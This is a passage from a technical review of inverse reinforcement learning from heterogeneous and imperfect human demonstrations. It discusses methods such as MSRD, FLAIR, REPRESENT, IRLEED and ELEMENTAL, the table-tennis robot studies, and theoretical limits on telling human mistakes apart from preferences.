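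To test MSRD with people, Chen and colleagues asked ten graduate students to guide a robot arm through forehand and backhand pushes, slices and topspins. They assigned each stroke and kept a recording only if the ball landed on the far side and the movement closely resembled the assigned stroke. This gave MSRD the correctly labeled, successful demonstrations it requires. After 30 minutes of training per stroke, the robot hit 83% of the balls, and with topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90%.

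The researchers then edited the recordings so that the ball missed, and R₀'s average score fell from 1.476 to 1.284, so R₀ responds to where the ball goes. But the edits did not change the arm's movement, so the test could not show whether R₀ also rewards a way of moving that the students shared.

### One demonstration at a time

MSRD has to have all the demonstrations, with their labels, before it starts. A household robot would instead meet its users one after another, and they would not label their lessons. Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, designed a method called FLAIR for this situation. When a demonstration arrives, FLAIR first tries to reproduce it by mixing the policies it already has:

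$$a = \sum_j w_j a_j, \qquad a_j \sim \pi_j(s), \qquad w_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

Each existing policy proposes an action, and the robot takes the weighted average. A push, for example, might be reproduced as part topspin and part slice. FLAIR tries random sets of weights, runs the resulting mixtures, and measures how far the states they visit differ from those in the demonstration. An average of two good strokes could easily miss the ball, but this would show up in the states the mixture visits. If a mixture comes close enough to the demonstration, by a threshold the user sets, FLAIR keeps its weights and trains no new policy. Otherwise it trains a policy on the demonstration with AIRL, and adds it as a new strategy if it fits better than the best mixture.

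FLAIR then updates R₀ and the strategy rewards as MSRD does, but adds a loss called between-class discrimination. If a demonstration has a weight of 0.3 on some strategy, this loss trains that strategy's reward to make the demonstration 0.3 times as probable as the one that founded the strategy. On the pendulum, the extra loss helped FLAIR distinguish the styles, improving the average return from −129.6 to −38.5, but it did not improve the estimate of the shared goal (R₀'s correlation was 0.954 without the loss and 0.953 with it).

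That estimate was much worse on harder tasks. R₀'s correlation with the ground truth was 0.614 on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and 0.582 on Bipedal Walker, a two-legged robot, where it accounted for only about a third of the variation in true returns. Chen and colleagues point out that they had changed the tasks so that runs continue after a failure, which lets large penalties build up and makes a high correlation harder to reach. FLAIR still had higher correlations than MSRD and AIRL, and higher returns on all three tasks.

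MSRD did poorly in the same experiments, even though it had the true strategy labels. On Lunar Lander, its average return was −9,895, compared with −7,418 for AIRL trained on each demonstration separately. On Bipedal Walker, MSRD averaged −74,166 and AIRL −30,637. A shared reward can evidently make the policies worse, at least when there are few demonstrations and the task is hard.

In a larger test, the researchers made 100 demonstrations from five base policies and 95 random mixtures of them. FLAIR created 17 strategies on the pendulum, 10 on Lunar Lander and 6 on Bipedal Walker, far fewer than 100 but more than the five that would have been enough in principle. The order in which demonstrations arrive may be one reason, because mixing can only produce behaviour in between the existing policies. If an even blend of topspin and slice arrives first, FLAIR cannot produce a pure slice from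 it and has to add a strategy.

FLAIR's test with people was larger than MSRD's. One person demonstrated a push, a slice, a topspin and a lob, and the researchers trained a policy for each. They then recorded 28 participants demonstrating their preferred stroke, built 20 mixtures of the four policies, and found the mixture closest to each participant's demonstrations. In a second session, participants rated the robot's attempts, shown in random order. The closest mixture scored 66.9 out of 80 for doing the task and 96.6 out of 120 for matching the participant's style. A policy trained from scratch on the participant's own demonstrations scored 56.6 and 90.0, but this policy had only 20 practice episodes, and several participants called its movements jerky or noisy.

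The study supports mixing policies as a quick way to personalise a robot. The researchers trained the four base policies by imitation and chose the mixtures by comparing states, without a learned reward, so the study did not test the split between goal and style.

DROID extends the split to settings where the learner has only recordings and cannot practise. It separates a shared part from a personal part in the policy as well as in the reward. Jayanthi and colleagues applied it to routes that 37 NASA planners had drawn for the Curiosity rover over 154 Martian days. On days not used in training, DROID's routes ended about 90% closer to the goal than those of the next best method. However, it needed each route to be labelled with its planner, and it had only two to five days of data from each planner.

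### Players who differ and also fall short

MSRD and FLAIR both assume that their demonstrators are good at the task, an assumption that *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024) also criticises. SSRR allows for weak demonstrators but treats them as all having the same style. In *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators*, Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025) combine the two approaches in a method called REPRESENT. It runs SSRR's first two phases on each strategy separately to get a curve of return against noise for each. It then fits R₀ and all the strategy rewards S_i together, so that R₀ + S_i matches the curve for strategy i.

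The loss again penalises large strategy rewards. It also includes a version of between-class discrimination, which should make each strategy's reward give lower scores to the other strategies. However, the printed formula omits FLAIR's mixture weights, so minimising it would make the scores more similar.

The demonstrators in the main experiments were DIAYN policies that the researchers stopped training early, with two strategies per task. These are the correlations with the ground-truth reward on Hopper:

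| Reward function | REPRESENT | SSRR | MSRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy 1 | 0.938 | 0.933 | 0.653 |
| Strategy 2 | 0.957 | 0.916 | 0.704 |
| Task (SSRR trained on merged data) | 0.949 | 0.578 | 0.551 |

SSRR did almost as well as REPRESENT when it learned from one strategy at a time, and much worse when the researchers merged the data. Mixing styles therefore did most of the damage, and a user who has strategy labels can avoid much of it by running SSRR once per strategy. REPRESENT's advantage is that it also produces a single task reward, and that its rewards train better policies:

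| Policy | Demonstrations | REPRESENT | SSRR | MSRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, strategy 1 | 1,198 | 1,316 | 1,188 | 1,149 |
| Hopper, strategy 2 | 1,588 | 2,893 | 1,563 | 1,443 |
| HalfCheetah, strategy 1 | 1,243 | 3,930 | −256 | 1,201 |
| HalfCheetah, strategy 2 | 1,173 | 3,861 | 2,014 | 1,410 |

SSRR's reward function had a correlation of 0.913 but led to a return of −256, so a high correlation again did not mean that the reward worked well in training.

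If R₀ captured the whole task and the strategy rewards S_i captured only style, a policy trained on R₀ alone should do the task at least as well as policies that also used a strategy reward. On Hopper, the R₀-only policy scored 1,692, well below the 2,893 of the policy that also used S₂. On HalfCheetah, it scored 3,540, below the policies for both strategies. The strategy rewards may have captured some information about the task, or they may have made training easier.

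An ablation on Hopper, which removed parts of the loss, supports the same conclusion. Without the penalty on S_i, the return of the policy trained on R₀ rose from 1,692 to 1,785, while the returns for the two strategies fell to 1,090 and 2,269. Xue and colleagues interpret this as trading diversity for task performance. Removing the discrimination loss lowered all three returns. The paper reports no measure of spread for these figures, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

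In REPRESENT's test with human data, the experimenters steered a Franka robot arm by keyboard in a simulated kitchen to move a kettle to a burner. One strategy pushed the body of the kettle and the other held the handle. The score is the negative distance from the goal, summed over the run. The policies for the two strategies scored −121.9 and −169.2, barely better than the demonstrations (−122.9 and −174.5). The policy trained on R₀ scored −106.5, so leaving out the style helped here, unlike on Hopper. Plain imitation scored −468 and −529.

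Returns fell when Xue and colleagues added a third strategy on HalfCheetah, although having more strategies should in theory make it easier to see what the strategies share. They went from 3,930 to 2,279 for the first strategy, from 3,861 to 3,221 for the second, and from 3,540 to 2,901 for the task policy. All three were still far above the demonstrations' average of about 1,200, and Xue and colleagues call the results promising. But they report no test with more than three strategies, and a robot in general use would encounter many more.

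Xue and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the lack of tests on physical robots and the need for known strategy labels. They get the labels by assuming that each person has exactly one strategy, so they would treat someone who slices one day and plays topspin the next as having a single style.

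## Telling mistakes from preferences

When a player's stroke differs from the best possible one, a robot learning from it has to decide whether to correct the difference or keep it. MSRD's equation, R_i = R₀ + α_i S_i, fits either choice. In the future-work section of the MSRD paper, Chen and colleagues suggest that a demonstrator's suboptimality might be "a person-specific augmentation of a task reward", which they call analogous to their own model. S_i would then describe a fault that the robot should drop, whereas everywhere else in the paper it describes a style that the robot should keep.

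### One soft stroke, two players

Two players could each guide the robot's arm through ten strokes, nine soft and one hard, and produce identical recordings. One is weak and wants to hit hard but rarely manages it. The other is gentle, wants an easy rally, and hit one ball too hard by accident. Under the maximum-entropy formula, odds of 9 to 1 mean that the reward for a soft stroke is ln 9 (about 2.2) points higher than for a hard one. The formula depends only on the recordings, so a learner that uses it infers this difference for both players. The result is right for the gentle player but has the wrong sign for the weak one, who prefers hard strokes.

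SSRR and MSRD each assume in advance whether differences between demonstrations are mistakes or preferences. SSRR's table-tennis robot learned to hit faster than its teachers, which a player who prefers soft hits would call a failure. If other players hit harder, MSRD would probably treat soft hitting as a style, and the robot would keep hitting softly for a weak player who wanted more power. REPRESENT allows for both mistakes and styles, but someone has to label the strategies first, and most of the problem is deciding whether soft hitting is a strategy.

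Further observation might help. If the weak player hits harder with a lighter paddle, lack of strength becomes the more likely explanation. But this assumes that the lighter paddle changed how hard the player could hit without changing how hard the player wanted to hit.

### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this problem. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases and limitations. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R).

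Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed policy. The theorem holds even if the observer knows the policy perfectly. Ordinary reward ambiguity can shrink when an observer watches an optimal agent in many environments, but this kind need not.

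The usual way to choose between explanations is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs a planner and its reward. They find three very short explanations that fit any policy:

- The person wants nothing and acts this way regardless.
- The person wants exactly what they do, and gets one point for each action they take.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do, and always picks the worst action.

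A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify how strongly each bias acts. For example, irrelevant numbers can shift how much people will pay for something, and a full explanation would have to include why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann say their arguments for this part are mostly qualitative.

Another part of their result does not depend on how complex people are. Take any planner and reward that fit the behaviour, then reverse both, so that the person wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way. The behaviour stays the same and the program is only slightly longer. A preference for simplicity therefore can't determine even the sign of the reward, which is what separates the weak player from the gentle one. (This assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could give any chosen explanation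 the shortest program.)

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or how they go wrong, and that it cannot get these from observation alone. They call this "no reason for despair". People judge each other's goals and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

### How wrong the model can be

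Standard IRL avoids the impossibility result by assuming a planner in advance, usually a noisily rational one. This model is specific but describes people inaccurately. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out how much error in the model a learner can tolerate. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are reversed.

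If the learner misjudges how random a person's choices are overall, the inferred reward changes in scale but still ranks policies the same way, so this common error is harmless. In the table-tennis example, the learner might estimate the advantage of a soft stroke as 1.1 or 4.4 points instead of 2.2, but the soft stroke would still score higher than the hard one.

Errors about how much a person discounts the future are far more serious. The learner cannot guarantee a reward within a distance of 0.5 of the true one, however small the error. For example, a person's true reward might include 980 points for entering some state and a loss of 1,000 points for leaving it one step later. With a discount factor of 0.98, the later loss is worth 980 points on entry, so it cancels the gain and the person neither seeks nor avoids the state. A learner that assumes 0.99 values the loss at 990, so it has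 to value entry about 10 points too highly to explain why the person does not avoid the state. If the gain and the loss were both 100 times larger, the error would grow to 1,000 points, but the person's behaviour would not change.

Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for errors about how actions change the world. A learner can make such an error about the weak player if it overestimates the player's strength and so is wrong about which strokes were possible. They also show that, for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with reward, tiny changes in the observed policy can accompany very large errors in the inferred reward.

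These are worst-case results over very broad sets of reward functions. Few people would have a reward like the one with the 980-point gain, and Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out such rewards might avoid some of the problems. But the learner would need a way to ensure that it doesn't also rule out the true reward.

A person's bias can even help a learner that knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person walks away from a hole regardless of the rewards nearby, so the learner can't tell from this choice which reward they prefer. An optimist risks the hole to head for the larger reward, which shows the learner their preference.

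### Learning the biases from data

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes improving a model of human behaviour either by adding detail by hand or by learning the model from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues tried learning the model in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). They give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. A noisily rational model can't distinguish a student who underestimated the work from one who wanted to finish even later and overestimated it.

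Shah and colleagues simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator in small grid mazes. Some were short-sighted, some gave in to nearby temptations, and some misjudged risks. Half the demonstrators also acted somewhat randomly. The method inferred the rewards while a neural network learned how each demonstrator planned. It assumed that a demonstrator plans the same way in similar mazes and is close to optimal. To build in the second assumption, the researchers first trained the network to imitate an optimal planner.

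On average, the inferred rewards led to about 86% of the greatest possible reward. The same kind of network reached 80% when the researchers trained it to assume noisy rationality, and 67% when trained to assume perfect rationality. But when they left out the near-optimal starting point and learned everything from the data, the result fell to about 3%.

That version was still the best at predicting behaviour. For an optimal demonstrator in new mazes, it predicted 72.4% of actions correctly, compared with 63.6% for the version that started near-optimal. But its inferred rewards led to only 2.6% of the possible reward, compared with 88.5% for the other version. This is roughly what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, since a flexible planner can explain the behaviour with almost any reward.

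The neural planner was also inaccurate. With an exact planner, the result for an optimal demonstrator was 98.1%, and Shah and colleagues conclude that the approximation reduced performance more than learning the biases improved it. However, the exact planner reached only 8.7% with a demonstrator whose sole fault was noise, compared with at least 87% with every noise-free demonstrator, including the biased ones. Biased demonstrators often still ended up at the best square in these mazes, so bias may do more harm in other tasks. The study included no human demonstrators.

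### Narrow tasks and many demonstrators

A defender of IRL could accept all these results. Inferring goals always requires assumptions, even when people infer each other's. Some assumptions are reasonable in a narrow task, such as that table-tennis players nearly always want the ball to land on the table. Data from many people can also reveal when an assumption fits only some of them.

Chen's simulations show that methods based on such assumptions can work when the assumptions are true. But the researchers built each method's assumption into the simulated demonstrators, so the results cannot show how often it holds for people.

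MSRD's table-tennis study is better evidence that a narrow task helps, because it used human players and R₀ responded to where the ball went. But the researchers assigned the strokes and filtered the recordings, which removed much of the uncertainty about what the players were trying to do. A soft push that landed could still have passed the filter even if the player hadn't meant it to be soft.

The evidence that having many demonstrators helps comes mainly from MSRD's pendulum test, where the demonstrators departed from the goal in different ways. But if most players at a club hit softly because they are beginners, they share that fault just as they share the backswing, and more recordings from the club will make softness look more like part of the goal.

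*Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, by Mark Beliaev and Ramtin Pedarsani, makes the opposite assumption to MSRD about the differences between people. Their method, IRLEED, models demonstrator i as

$$R_i(s,a) = R_0(s,a) + \epsilon_i(s,a), \qquad \pi_i(a|s) \propto \exp\left(\beta_i Q_i(s,a)\right)$$

Q_i(s,a) is the long-run value of action a under R_i, ε_i is the person's error about the true reward, and β_i is their precision. If β_i is zero, they act at random, and if it is large, they nearly always choose what they think is best. When R₀ and ε_i are neural networks, IRLEED penalises large values of ε_i, much as MSRD penalises S_i. The sum therefore has the same form in both methods, but IRLEED treats the personal part as a mistake and trains its final policy without it. That policy would suit the weak player if other players hit harder, but it would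 override the gentle player's preference.

MSRD requires only near-optimal demonstrations, so Beliaev and Pedarsani slightly overstate the contrast when they say that MSRD and FLAIR assume optimal ones. But MSRD has no separate term for error.

In a grid world with simulated demonstrators, IRLEED's policies did 30.3% better on average than those from maximum-entropy IRL, across 121 combinations of accuracy and precision. On two Atari games, with a mixture of simulated and human play, IRLEED scored 17% higher than a standard IRL method and 41% higher than an earlier method that models demonstrators' expertise but not their reward errors. The human recordings helped little on their own because their colours and timing did not match the simulator, but adding them to the simulated data raised IRLEED's scores.

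The grid-world test drew each demonstrator's reward errors at random around zero, so the errors tended to cancel out across demonstrators. In a club full of beginners, they would not. IRLEED also gives more weight to precise demonstrators when it updates R₀, so a player who hits softly every time could have more influence than one whose shots vary. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is one of several that fit their model equally well, and that they cannot guarantee finding it.

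### Adding words and pictures

Chen's later work adds information from outside the recorded behaviour. *ELEMENTAL* (Chen, Moorman and Gombolay, 2025) uses a vision-language model to suggest what might matter in a task. The model receives the simulator's code, a written description of the task and a picture of a demonstration. For a walking robot, the picture overlays several moments of the movement, and for a robot arm, it shows four key frames that experts chose. The model then writes a program that computes features φ(s), such as forward speed or how upright the robot is.

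The reward is a weighted sum of these features, R(s) = θ · φ(s), and IRL fits the weights. It adjusts them in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta \approx \mathbb{E}_{\text{demonstrations}}\left[\sum_{s} \phi(s)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{policy}}\left[\sum_{s} \phi(s)\right]$$

If forward speed is higher in the demonstrations than in the robot's own behaviour, the weight on speed goes up. After training, the vision-language model receives the average features of both behaviours and revises its program, and the process repeats.

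Chen and colleagues tested ELEMENTAL on nine simulated robot tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the vision-language model. They compared it with plain imitation, with IRL without the drafted features, and with EUREKA, in which a language model writes the whole reward function from a text description. Imitation managed only the simpler tasks and plain IRL failed at most of them. ELEMENTAL beat EUREKA on eight of the nine tasks, by 42.3% on average. These are some of the scores, each the best of three runs:

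| Task | EUREKA | ELEMENTAL | ELEMENTAL without the picture | Training on the benchmark's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 215.91 | 233.92 | 178.68 | 260.14 |
| Fly a quadcopter | −0.22 | −0.30 | −1.01 | −0.27 |
| Open a cabinet | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Walk on four legs (Ant) | 6.88 | 8.49 | 8.16 | 7.00 |
| Turn an object in a robot hand | 0.00 | 2.71 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

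EUREKA never produced a working program on the robot-hand task, and Chen and colleagues counted this as a 100% improvement for ELEMENTAL. The picture seems to matter a lot on the cabinet task. The robot-hand result is harder to interpret. An unrelated picture gave a score of 2.33 there, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

To check whether GPT-4o had memorised published rewards, the researchers changed the Ant task by reordering the robot's sensor readings, weakening gravity, or asking the robot to run backwards. ELEMENTAL outperformed EUREKA by an average of 41.3% across the original task and these three variants, but took about two and a half times as long to run.

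In ELEMENTAL, the text affects only the choice and form of the features, so it may not distinguish the two table-tennis players. If one asked for power and the other for a gentle rally, both requests would probably produce a feature for ball speed, and IRL would then fit that feature's weight to the same soft strokes.

Something similar happened when a simulated humanoid learned to run. The demonstrations had an average uprightness of 0.94 and the learned policy had 0.99, so IRL gave uprightness a negative weight. The demonstrator had probably leaned because it was running fast, but the negative weight rewarded leaning for its own sake. After the vision-language model revised its features, the weight became positive. Revision can correct this kind of mistake, but it relies on the model's standard for good running, which may not be the user's.

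Chen and colleagues warn that the vision-language model may hallucinate or rely too much on its training, and that performance falls when the demonstrations are poor. Their five demonstrations per task came from policies trained by reinforcement learning, so the experiments did not test whether words and pictures help with human mistakes. A newer model than GPT-4o might draft better features, but their weights would still come from the demonstrations.

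*Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents SECURE, a method that lets users mark states as nearly dangerous, such as a coffee cup tilted too far. The robot can then block actions that lead to those states, even if its learned policy favours them. But SECURE treats every state in a task demonstration as safe, so a user who carelessly tilts the cup while teaching may train the robot to treat that tilt as safe.

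### Whose reward the tests measure

In the simulated experiments, a learned reward counts as accurate if it agrees with the benchmark's ground-truth reward. This fairly tests whether a method can recover a known function, but the benchmark's designers wrote that function, and it may not match what a particular user wants. If a benchmark rewards ball speed, a hard-hitting robot would count as a success for both the weak player and the gentle one.

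Even within a benchmark, the reward may be a poor guide to success. On the robot-hand task, ELEMENTAL's learned reward had a correlation of only 0.31 with the ground-truth reward, but the policy trained on it scored 2.71, compared with 0.15 for a policy trained on the ground-truth reward. Both policies had the same training budget, so the ground-truth reward may just be slow to learn from.

With real people, there is usually no such function to compare against. Chen and colleagues made this point about MSRD's table-tennis study, where participants had instructions for a task but no formula to maximise.

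FLAIR's user study came closer to measuring what people wanted, because participants rated the robot themselves. In such a study, the gentle player could give a fast return a low score for style, while the weak player could welcome it. Ratings can also mislead, because people's judgements of their own values can change with the order of the questions, as Armstrong and Mindermann note.
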